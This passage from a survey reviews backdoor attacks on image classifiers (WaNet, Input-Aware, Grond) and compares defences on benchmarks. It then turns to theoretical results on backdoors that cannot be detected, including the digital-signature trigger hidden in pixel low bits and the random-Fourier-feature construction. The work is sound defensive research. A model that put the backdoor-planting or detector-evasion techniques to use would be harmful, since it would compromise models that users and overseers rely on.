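Nguyen and Tran's negative result and Beatrix's positive one concern different attacks, but both could hold even for the same model. Spectral signatures reduces each image to a single number, while Beatrix uses a Gram matrix for each power, and with 512 channels each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. Spectral signatures also finds its direction from a mixture of clean and triggered images, whereas Beatrix compares each image with examples that the defender trusts. In plots by Beatrix's designers, Input-Aware's clean and triggered representations overlap along the two directions of greatest variation and separate only after conversion to Gram features.

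Abad and colleagues describe WaNet as stealthy in input space but not in feature space, meaning that its trigger is hard to find in the image but not in the activations. Their review apparently relies on *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025), all of whose authors also worked on the review, so the two sources are not independent. That paper supports the point with t-SNE plots, which project high-dimensional data into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Such plots can suggest clusters but don't measure how well a detector would separate them.

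FeatureRE's success in detecting WaNet models is firmer evidence. Researchers have also seldom studied stealth inside the model. Only nine of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed report any measure of how stealthy the attacks were.

### Backdoor neurons that are not quiet

Fine-Pruning first removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, but a neuron that is active on clean images can also matter to the backdoor. Suppose one neuron has an average activation of 0.1 on both clean and triggered images, while another averages 3 on clean images and 9 on triggered ones. Fine-Pruning removes the first, which does no harm, and leaves the second until late. Its failure against WaNet therefore doesn't establish Nguyen and Tran's other inference, that WaNet has no dominant backdoor neurons.

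Xu and Koffas instead measure how much each channel's output changes when the trigger is added:

TAC = average over clean images x of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(B(x))‖.

Here f_k(x) is the output of channel k. The second neuron scores high and the first scores zero. Xu and Koffas found that some channels in backdoored networks score far higher than any in a clean network. They then removed the channels that scored above a chosen cut-off. For each of ten earlier attacks, they could find a cut-off that lowered the ASR and kept clean accuracy high.

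A defender cannot compute this score without knowing the trigger, so it is useful for studying backdoors but not for removing them. It shows that a backdoor can depend on a limited number of neurons even when pruning the least active ones fails. FeatureRE had already provided similar evidence for WaNet and Input-Aware, where reversing a small set of activations disabled both backdoors with hardly any loss of accuracy.

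### Repairing the model

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can find or change such neurons in several ways. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), like BAN, makes small changes to the neurons' weights that can set off a backdoor without its trigger. It then prunes the neurons responsible.

CLP needs no images. It uses only the model's weights to estimate how strongly each channel could amplify a small change in its input, then prunes the channels with unusually high estimates.

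I-BAU changes the weights w by solving

min over w, max over δ, of the average of L(f(x + δ), y).

The inner search looks for a small change δ that makes the network misclassify clean images when added to them. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct label y despite δ. The two steps alternate. If δ comes to resemble a trigger, the network unlearns its response to that trigger.

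Plain fine-tuning on clean images can leave a backdoor intact, because the network already classifies those images well and the loss gives little reason to change anything. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM) asks for more. Instead of lowering the loss L(w) at the current weights, it lowers

max over e of L(w + e),

where e is any change to the weights up to a fixed size. The network must now stay accurate even when its weights shift in the worst direction. FT-SAM's developers noticed that neurons tied to a backdoor tend to have large weights, and designed the method to shrink them.

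Xu and Koffas ran all of these on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. Fine-Pruning used 2,500 clean images, CLP used none, and the other methods used 500. All figures are percentages.

| Repair | WaNet: clean accuracy | WaNet: ASR | Input-Aware: clean accuracy | Input-Aware: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.60 | 99.37 | 92.88 | 97.10 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.11 | 0.99 | 90.83 | 2.16 |
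| Fine-Pruning | 92.96 | 4.60 | 91.96 | 1.22 |
| CLP | 91.53 | 2.12 | 92.24 | 0.74 |
| ANP | 91.08 | 0.49 | 92.84 | 0.71 |
| I-BAU | 87.98 | 0.81 | 88.40 | 15.68 |
| FT-SAM | 90.89 | 1.03 | 92.18 | 2.87 |

Every method, including Fine-Pruning, removed most of both backdoors. The Fine-Pruning result seems to contradict Nguyen and Tran, probably because the two groups used the same name for different procedures. Nguyen and Tran describe only pruning, whereas Xu and Koffas prune and then fine-tune. Fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR to about 1% and 2%, so it probably caused most of the drop under Fine-Pruning too.

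I-BAU left BadNets with an ASR of 76.02%, far higher than either of the input-dependent attacks. This doesn't fit the idea that I-BAU works by rediscovering the trigger. I-BAU applies a single δ to all the images, so if it worked that way, a BadNets patch should be its easiest case and Input-Aware a hard one.

Plain fine-tuning also did worse against the older attacks, leaving BadNets with an ASR of 43.96% and Blended with 99.61%. The full comparison covers twelve earlier attacks. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 10.1% or less for all six in which the attacker controls the training or edits the weights, including WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack. The ASR stayed at about 44% or more for all six that only poison the data.

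Xu and Koffas don't discuss this division. They suggest that faint triggers need a few very influential features, and that pruning can easily target those features. Plain fine-tuning, however, doesn't target particular neurons. Training on near misses may make a backdoor fragile. A WaNet or Input-Aware network has to give the correct label when the trigger is slightly wrong, so a small shift in its weights could make it treat the right trigger as a wrong one. Differences in how the researchers trained the two kinds of model could also produce the pattern. Fine-tuning a WaNet model trained without noise mode would help tell these explanations apart.

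Another possible explanation, which motivates DSA by Wang and colleagues, is that fine-tuning easily erases backdoors whose triggered images lie among clean ones. If so, an attacker faces a trade-off, because such images are also harder to detect.

### Larger datasets and the cost in accuracy

The repairs were less reliable beyond CIFAR-10. Xu and Koffas also tested three of them on GTSRB and on 200 classes of ImageNet, where they used a different network, InceptionNeXt-Small. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

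| Repair | WaNet, GTSRB | Input-Aware, GTSRB | WaNet, ImageNet | Input-Aware, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.69 / 99.77 | 99.08 / 99.65 | 81.24 / 99.97 | 79.74 / 99.98 |
| CLP | 90.14 / 18.14 | 98.08 / 14.63 | 77.18 / 99.78 | 76.97 / 84.49 |
| I-BAU | 91.25 / 0.00 | 90.11 / 0.35 | 75.67 / 47.27 | 77.44 / 15.18 |
| FT-SAM | 92.18 / 0.45 | 92.72 / 0.10 | 80.41 / 0.66 | 75.49 / 0.68 |

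FT-SAM is the only one of the three that worked in every column. CLP barely weakened WaNet on ImageNet, and I-BAU left that backdoor working nearly half the time. Abad and colleagues found that I-BAU severely reduced clean accuracy on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset.

FT-SAM also made the WaNet model less accurate on GTSRB, raising its error rate on clean signs from 1.3% to 7.8%. A customer who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution would see roughly similar losses in models without backdoors, and a sixfold increase in misread traffic signs could do more harm than a backdoor that an attacker might never use. More clean images or gentler settings might reduce the loss.

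Xu and Koffas had a reason to want these repairs to succeed against other attacks, because they were presenting their own attack that resists the repairs. Other groups' results support the general finding but not the exact numbers. For example, Wang and colleagues also tested feature shift tuning, which fine-tunes a model while pushing it away from its original state, on BppAttack with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. They report a remaining ASR of 0.2%, compared with Xu and Koffas's 26.83%. Wang and colleagues used about twice as many clean images, which may explain part of the difference.

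### Whether the backdoor stays away

These figures describe each model right after its repair, so they don't show whether the backdoor would return if the owner kept training the model, for example on new data. Further training might reverse the weight changes made by fine-tuning, whereas pruning deletes neurons outright. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning the repaired models again, once on clean images alone and once with a few triggered images added, and tracking the ASR. The second test would need a comparison with a model that never had a backdoor, since a few triggered images might plant a new one.

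A low ASR for one trigger also does not rule out others, such as the alternative triggers that Abad, Franch and colleagues found in repaired models. An owner who tests a repaired model only with the trigger that prompted the repair could miss them.

### Defences against attacks that expect repair

Some later attacks, such as Grond, are designed to be inconspicuous in the image, the activations and the weights at once. Xu and Koffas, who developed Grond, found that it still had an ASR of 77% to 80% on CIFAR-10 even after FT-SAM. One of the two defences they then tailored to Grond used the real trigger, which an ordinary defender would not have, to find and prune the channels that responded most. This weakened the backdoor but also lowered clean accuracy, so both apparently depended on the same neurons.

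The other defence added random noise to the network's normalisation layers, in the hope that the backdoor would break before ordinary classification did. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy dropped from 94.16% to 84.30%, while the ASR rose from 98.04% to 99.74%. A clean model lost about as much accuracy, so the drop didn't distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one either.

CT, a defence that works on the training data, had more success, at least when the attacker poisoned many images. It trains a model on the suspect dataset together with clean images that carry random labels. The random labels stop the model from learning what the classes look like, but not from learning the link between trigger and target class. Any training image whose label this model still predicts correctly is suspicious. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, CT found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images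 and wrongly flagged 671 of the 47,500 clean ones. With 1% poisoned, it found 208 of 500 and wrongly flagged 6,690 clean images. Xu and Koffas attribute the failures to Grond's trigger, which resembles features of the target class, so the random labels disrupt it as well. CT also requires the poisoned dataset, which a dishonest trainer has no reason to provide with the finished model.

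## Independent benchmarks and evidence from deployed models

Most of the results so far come from researchers presenting their own attack or defence. They chose the settings, and a poor result for a rival method may only mean they put less effort into it. A benchmark reduces this problem by running many attacks and defences through the same code. BackdoorBench does this for image classifiers, and Abad and colleagues ran separate experiments for their 2025 review. Both included WaNet, but only BackdoorBench included Input-Aware.

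### BackdoorBench's scope and its rating

For the January 2024 version, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet). They used four network architectures and five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%. They report 11,492 evaluations out of 15,360 possible combinations, so about a quarter are missing. In the July revision, they expanded the software from 16 to 20 attacks and from 27 to 32 defences, but the number of evaluations stayed the same. The results therefore date from early 2024 and don't cover later attacks such as Lilith and DSA.

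To compare defences by a single number, Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2.

ΔASR and ΔACC are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy that the defence causes, expressed as fractions. In the repair tests by Xu and Koffas, plain fine-tuning cut WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.37% to 0.99% and its clean accuracy from 93.60% to 91.11%. The drops are 0.984 and 0.025, so the DER is (0.984 − 0.025 + 1) / 2 = 0.98.

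A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5. One that made the same network label every picture "truck" would reduce the ASR to zero and clean accuracy to 10%, yet it would score higher, at 0.58. The DER also gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR. FT-SAM scores 0.96 on the WaNet model for GTSRB, although it made the model misclassify about six times as many signs. A low DER can also mean that the backdoor hardly worked before the defence. If the ASR was only 30%, removing the backdoor completely gives at most 0.65.

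Most defences scored well against BadNets. Wu and colleagues single out Blended as a strong attack. Defences had a low DER against it on all four datasets, although its trigger is the same for every image. A backdoor can evidently be hard to remove without an input-dependent trigger.

Dataset size also mattered, as adversarial neuron pruning worked well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB but much less well on Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues also checked whether defences restored the correct labels of triggered images. They mostly did on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, many images that no longer went to the target class still received a wrong label. The DER doesn't measure these errors.

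### WaNet and Input-Aware under other people's code

Wu and colleagues publish their ratings for individual attacks as coloured charts, but Xu and colleagues give figures for WaNet from running BackdoorBench's code themselves. They trained eleven models on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was 90.05%, and the ASR reached 90% in only eight of the eleven models. Nguyen and Tran had reported 94.15% clean accuracy for their main model and an average ASR of 99.40% over eight random warping fields.

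The unfinished learning-rate schedule described earlier explains much of the difference. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with one that ran to completion, clean accuracy rose to 92.69% and the backdoor worked in all eleven models. The remaining gap of about 1.5 points could come from BackdoorBench's shorter training. Independent researchers can therefore get WaNet to work, but it is sensitive to how the attacker trains the network.

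Xu and colleagues also tried to train never-poisoned twins for Input-Aware, as they had for WaNet, and accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. All five Input-Aware twins failed this test. One possible reason is that some of the generator's triggers act as adversarial examples, which would support the NeurIPS reviewer who asked what the backdoor adds. The failed twins are only weak evidence for this, because their ASR could have been just above 5%, far below the 99% of the full attack.

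In the same runs, Xu and colleagues independently tested how easily WaNet's backdoor can be removed. They applied three repairs to each model: fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to imitate it. They counted a backdoor as removed if the ASR fell to 5% or less.

| Backdoor | Repairs that removed it |
|---|---|
| WaNet, unfinished schedule | 21 of 24 |
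| WaNet, finished schedule | 33 of 33 |
| BadNets, finished schedule | 33 of 33 |
| Blended and three other data-poisoning attacks | 1 of 69 |

This agrees with Xu and Koffas's finding that fine-tuning removes WaNet easily and Blended hardly at all. Properly trained WaNet models were even easier to repair, so poor training doesn't explain why the earlier ones were easy to repair. The two groups disagree on BadNets. In Xu and Koffas's test, where 5% of the images carried triggers, fine-tuning left an ASR of 43.96%. Wu and colleagues noticed a similar contrast between poisoning rates. At 5%, the backdoored model they examined already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, and fine-tuning changed it little, whereas at 10% it classified only 92% correctly and fine-tuning changed it more.

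Wu and colleagues also calculated how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values, which may help explain why some backdoors are fragile. In the direction where the curvature λ is greatest, a shift of length r raises the loss by about λr²/2. For the WaNet model on clean images, λ was 176.2, so a shift of 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.88. The loss on triggered images also curved steeply for Input-Aware, WaNet and BadNets, but it was nearly flat for LF, which uses a fixed faint pattern.

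LF was one of the three other attacks in the last row of the table. A small change to the weights should disable a backdoor in a steep place but not one in a flat place. The results for WaNet, BadNets and LF fit this rule, but three attacks are too few to establish it. The unfinished schedule may also have contributed to WaNet's high value on clean images.

### The public leaderboard

BackdoorBench has a public leaderboard, which its developers describe as covering all attacks against all defences. In their October 2026 audit, Xu and colleagues found that the benchmark's BppAttack models were under-trained in the same way as its WaNet and Input-Aware models. At poisoning rates up to 5%, these three attacks had the lowest clean accuracy in 30 of 31 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their clean accuracy was 2.1 points below that of the other attacks on average with PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10,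 and 10 points below with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100.

Some repairs seem to improve the WaNet models' clean accuracy because they mostly complete the training that the benchmark cut short. In Xu and colleagues' own runs, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD raised the clean accuracy of the unfinished models by 3.07 points on average. When the models had completed the full training schedule, the gain was only 0.25 points, small enough to be chance.

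The DER does not reflect such gains, because its formula counts any rise in clean accuracy as zero. Some researchers have nevertheless presented them as a merit of their defence. CGD's developers, for example, reported that it improved clean accuracy on WaNet by 3.4%. When Xu and colleagues ran CGD on a twin with no working backdoor, the gain was about two thirds of that on the backdoored model. With the finished schedule, but still on the twin, CGD lowered accuracy by 0.41 points.

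Correcting the training schedule reversed only three of the 28 pairwise comparisons between eight defences against WaNet, so the leaderboard is a reasonable guide to which defences work best on WaNet. It is a poor guide to how much they reduce accuracy or how accurate a well-trained WaNet model can be.

### Experiments on larger images

In their November 2025 review, Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. They used four architectures, poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. The experiments took more than 170 days of computing.

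Their most striking result is that, on ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift kept clean accuracy high, at about 71%, while holding the ASR to 0.7% or less against BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Without a defence, the WaNet networks averaged 70.6% clean accuracy, so Meta-Sift apparently reduced accuracy very little.

Meta-Sift selects a probably clean subset of a suspect training dataset, and the defender trains on that subset. Its success against WaNet therefore applies only when WaNet is used as a data-poisoning attack. Like any dataset cleaning, it does not protect a customer who receives a finished model from a dishonest trainer.

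Half of the defences in the review have the same limitation:

| What the defender must have | Defences tested | Can this customer use them? |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset, before training | Meta-Sift, incompatibility clustering | No |
| The dataset and control of training | Spectral signatures, Trap and Replace, Reback, PDB, ABL, CBD | No |
| The finished model | Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN to detect a backdoor; NAD, I-BAU and AIBD to repair the model; Scale-Up and BadExpert to screen inputs | Yes |

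The next table compares Meta-Sift with the repairs and input screens that a customer could use. The figures are percentages at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over the attacks and architectures whose experiments finished. AIBD took too long on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
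| I-BAU | 38.6 | 25.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| AIBD | 2.8 | 17.4 | – | – |
| BadExpert | 82.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| Scale-Up | 61.2 | 78.0 | 19.0 | 87.1 |
| Meta-Sift | 12.2 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 |

On ImageNet-1K, none of the customer's options worked well on average. NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. Its ASR of 50% probably means that half of the resulting networks assigned every image to the target class. BadExpert preserved accuracy but let most triggers through, although Abad and colleagues note that WaNet was an exception. BadExpert is therefore the most promising of these methods for a customer worried about WaNet on large images. Meta-Sift's success didn't extend to CIFAR-100, where it reduced clean accuracy to about 12%.

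The WaNet backdoors in these experiments were weak. With no defence, their ASR on ImageNet-1K, averaged over the poisoning rates, was between 48% and 68%, depending on the network. Huang and colleagues had also found WaNet hard to plant in large images. A defence that blocks these backdoors might not block one that an attacker has taken the time to tune until it works every time.

### Default settings and missing tests

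Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. This treats all the methods alike, but most of their developers had tuned those defaults on small images. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences as a result. I-BAU is probably one of them. In their tests on ImageNet-1K, it left the model with an accuracy of 1.7%. Xu and Koffas had earlier applied it to a WaNet model for 200 ImageNet classes, and the repaired model was still 75.67% accurate. Xu and Koffas used a different network and fewer classes, so the settings may not account for the whole difference, but their result makes it unlikely that I-BAU is as poor on ImageNet-1K as the 1.7% suggests.

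The experiments also leave out the Input-Aware attack, plain fine-tuning, and FT-SAM, the repair that had done best in Xu and Koffas's tests on GTSRB and ImageNet. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the ASR varied considerably for more than half of the defences, so small differences between averages mean little. Their literature survey covers nine leading conferences and no journals, and their experiments use only images.

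Some of the gaps they found in the 183 defence papers matter particularly for input-dependent triggers. Only about 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Input-Aware and WaNet were designed to get past the defences of their day, so a defence tested only against BadNets and Blended, the most commonly tested attacks, has not been tested against this kind of attack. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K. Only nine papers report how stealthy their test attacks were, so readers often can't tell whether a defence was tested against an attack that hides in the activations as well as in the image.

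Most papers also don't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor. For a customer this may be the commonest case. If a share p of downloaded models have backdoors, Xu and colleagues calculate the expected loss of accuracy from repairing every model as

(1 − p) × (loss on an honest model) + p × (loss on a backdoored one).

In their BadNets experiments on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.13 points for a clean model and 1.01 for a backdoored one. I-BAU lowered it by 5.70 and 3.85 points, respectively. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, repairing all of them would lower accuracy by an average of 0.14 points with fine-tuning and 5.68 with I-BAU. Clean models account for nearly all of both averages. Fine-tuning every downloaded model would thus reduce accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, and it would probably be effective against WaNet and Input-Aware.

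### The TrojAI programme

From 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran the TrojAI programme to study the problem facing a customer who has a finished model but knows little or nothing about its training data. Outside teams submitted detectors, which evaluators including the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested on mixtures of clean and backdoored models. The first round, in June 2020, covered image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and large language models, and in 2024 the programme added rounds on repairing backdoored models.

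The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes two approaches to detection that emerged. One looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison, but on large networks the traces of a backdoor become too faint for this method. The other, trigger inversion, takes more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. The evaluators built the test models themselves, so these rounds tested detectors but don't show how often backdoors occur in deployed models.

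The programme also found what it calls natural Trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Natural Trojans complicate any search for backdoors, because a small pattern that trigger inversion finds to send many images to one class may have been planted by an attacker or learned by accident. The customer may want to reject the model in either case, but the pattern alone does not show that the model was attacked.

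The TrojAI report describes removing a backdoor completely, without harming normal performance, as an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. The low ASRs for WaNet and Input-Aware after repair are compatible with this. A researcher who planted a backdoor can apply its trigger after the repair and measure what is left, but a customer doesn't know the trigger.

### Malicious files and backdoored weights

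Some file formats can carry program code that runs when the user loads the model, so a downloaded model file might steal passwords even if its weights contain no backdoor. A scanner can look for such code, and a format that stores only numbers cannot contain it. Neither precaution helps against Input-Aware or WaNet, because their backdoors consist of ordinary weights. The TrojAI report also describes architecture backdoors, in which the attacker alters a component such as a pooling layer. Rebuilding the network from a trusted design and loading only the weights would remove an architecture backdoor, but not one that the network had learned.

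Reports of malicious models on a public repository are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of backdoors like these. An investigator would have to show that the model misbehaves because of its weights, and ideally recover a trigger. For Input-Aware, recovering a trigger could mean reconstructing a generator that the attacker never published.

In all the experiments described here, researchers made the backdoored models for testing. The results show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone has done it. Measuring that would require a search of models in circulation, and finding no backdoors would be weak evidence if the detector misses most of them. If investigators check n randomly chosen models with a method that catches a share d of the backdoors, and they confirm none, then by a standard rule of thumb they can be about 95% confident that the share of backdoored models is below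 3/(nd).

FeatureRE detected 19 of 20 Input-Aware models, so with 1,000 models the limit would be about 0.3%. The older inversion methods in the same test detected roughly 15%, which would raise the limit to 2%. Both figures hold only if real attackers use the published recipe and have not trained their models to evade the detector. Investigators would also have to clear every false alarm without knowing what trigger to look for. A search of public repositories would miss a backdoored model that a dishonest trainer delivers privately to a single customer.

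## Theoretical limits on detection, and checks on the training itself

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest training provider can build some backdoors that no efficient detector will find. Their proofs cover specially constructed models, not models backdoored with Input-Aware or WaNet.

Here, a detector is any program that examines a model and labels it "backdoored" or "clean". A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector labels backdoored models and honestly trained ones "backdoored" at almost the same rate. For example, an efficient detector that flags 5% of clean models would also flag about 5% of backdoored ones. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the secret key's length. "Almost the same" means that, as the key gets longer, the difference between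 the two rates shrinks faster than any power of the key's length grows.

The definition also depends on what the detector can see. A detector with query access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while one with weight access has the complete network. A customer who receives a finished model usually has the weights, and so might still find a backdoor that is proven undetectable only under query access.

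### A hidden signature check

In a digital signature scheme, whoever holds the secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Without the secret key, no efficient program can produce a valid signature for a new message, even when given valid signatures on many other messages. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

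Goldwasser and colleagues start from any classifier h with two outputs, +1 and −1. They divide its input into a single bit b, a block σ as long as a signature, and the rest, w. The backdoored classifier is

h̃(w, b, σ) = (−1)ᵇ if σ is a valid signature of (w, b), and h(w, b, σ) otherwise.

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets b to choose the output, signs (w, b) with the secret key and writes the signature into σ. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. A 512-bit signature and the one-bit b would fit in the lowest bits of 513 of them, so no value would change by more than one brightness level.

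The two classifiers differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a detector that found a difference by querying them would have forged a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help the detector forge one, because the weights contain only the public key. Trigger inversion therefore fails even with access to the weights.

The weights can still reveal that a check exists. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it is backdoored, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) calls the check easy to discover by inspection. A customer could then reject the model without finding a trigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classification that withstood people who could only query it, but processing the signatures took a lot of computation.

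### A proved counterpart to non-reusability

The signature depends on the rest of the image, so copying it onto a different image makes it invalid. Input-Aware also requires that triggers not be reusable on other images, but Nguyen and Tran trained for this property and measured how often it held, whereas for the signature backdoor it follows from the assumption that nobody can forge signatures.

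Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger property, non-replicability. An observer who has the weights and receives triggered versions of many images of their choice is hardly any better at making a new triggered image than someone who has only the model. The property is defined by this comparison because an ordinary classifier may already have adversarial examples that anyone can find.

Input-Aware's cross-trigger test does not involve an observer who has both triggered images and their originals. With thousands of these pairs, an observer might be able to train a model to imitate the attacker's generator. For WaNet, a single pair would probably be enough to estimate the warping field.

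The signature backdoor is more fragile in return. Changing one bit of the message or the signature normally disables it, so saving the picture in a lossy format probably would too. WaNet's warp, by contrast, survived being photographed from a screen. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the signature trigger tolerate some changes.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

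For weight access, Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs only for much simpler models. Their main example, random Fourier features, is a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret vector. Adding that vector to any input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. If three terms contribute 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3, their sum changes from 0.7 to about −0.7, and the classification flips.

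The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a detector with the weights and the training data would have to solve lattice problems to tell the altered gᵢ from honest ones, and cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, under a different hardness assumption.

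The Fourier backdoor shows that a backdoor can be undetectable without an input-dependent trigger, because it uses the same secret vector for every input. This also means that anyone with one triggered input and its original can recover the vector by subtraction. Another weakness, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, is that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

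| Backdoor | Hidden from queries? | Hidden from someone with the weights? | Do triggered examples help others make new ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Proved | No | Proved not to |
| Random Fourier features | Proved | Proved | Yes, one pair is enough |
| Input-Aware | No proof | No, FeatureRE usually detects it | Unknown |
| WaNet | No proof | No, FeatureRE usually detects it | Probably, from one pair |

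Later researchers have tried to extend the weight-access result to deeper networks. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their backdoor is undetectable even by detectors with unlimited computing power, but they require a frozen random first layer and restrict how much the later layers can stretch or shrink distances. Unlike the earlier backdoor, theirs produces pairs of distant inputs with nearly the same output. Eggen and colleagues demonstrate a backdoor in ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, but only conjecture that it is undetectable.

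### What the theorems leave open for trained triggers

The existence of some undetectable backdoors doesn't mean that Input-Aware or WaNet is undetectable. Both attacks train the network to recognise the trigger from examples, and neither relies on a cryptographic problem to hide the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning the data would probably fail to hide a backdoor from someone with the weights.

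Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned data cannot have the secrecy of a digital signature. If an attacker needs 50,000 labelled examples to teach a network which inputs carry a trigger, a defender with another 50,000 from the same source can run the same training and get a network that recognises triggers about as well. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the attacker's own network has to learn it too.

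WaNet seems to fit this theorem, because its warping field and mixture of examples are fixed before training. Kaneko's proof requires training examples from one fixed distribution, so Input-Aware fits less well, since its triggers change as the generator learns. The theorem also assumes the defender has labelled triggered examples, which a customer with only a finished model lacks. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

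### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer could remove the signature backdoor without knowing it was there by training a new network to imitate the suspect model's answers on ordinary pictures. Those pictures almost certainly contain no valid signature, so the answers match the original classifier's and the new network cannot learn the signature check from them. This requires another training run, which the customer was trying to avoid.

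Fine-tuning the suspect model might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. By contrast, plain fine-tuning almost completely removed the WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors on CIFAR-10. However, a customer would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning changed nothing.

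Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over many randomly altered copies of each input. A trigger much smaller than the added noise then has little effect, however the attacker built the model. But the defender must know an upper limit on the trigger's size, and the true labels must vary smoothly enough for the averaging to preserve accuracy. Countering the visible patterns used by the Input-Aware attack would require a lot of noise.

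Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, identify another problem with smoothing. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that averaging nearby answers returns the wrong one. They instead query the model at random points far from the input and calculate the answer from those.

For example, suppose the correct answers follow the rule 3x + 2 and the attacker has corrupted the answer at x = 2. The defender queries x = 5 and x = 9 and gets 17 and 29. Based on the line through these points, the answer at x = 2 should be 8. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median of the estimates. The attacker can't corrupt most of the points, because the customer has already checked the model's overall accuracy.

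Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works when the true labels are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input values, d, but the effect of small errors does, so the model's typical error must be at most 1/(20d) of the error the defender will accept. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), that is less than one part in 61,000. They have similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

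These conditions concern the true labels, so an attacker who controls only the model can't violate them. But nobody knows a formula of this kind that separates trucks from frogs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different game, in which the backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to conceal how a program works.

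### Training the same steps on several servers

A customer who supplies the data and specifies the training can check the trainer's work instead. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), the customer hires one main server and several others from different companies. The main server trains the model in stretches of k steps and returns the weights after each. For some stretches, the customer sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other servers, then compares the models they all return.

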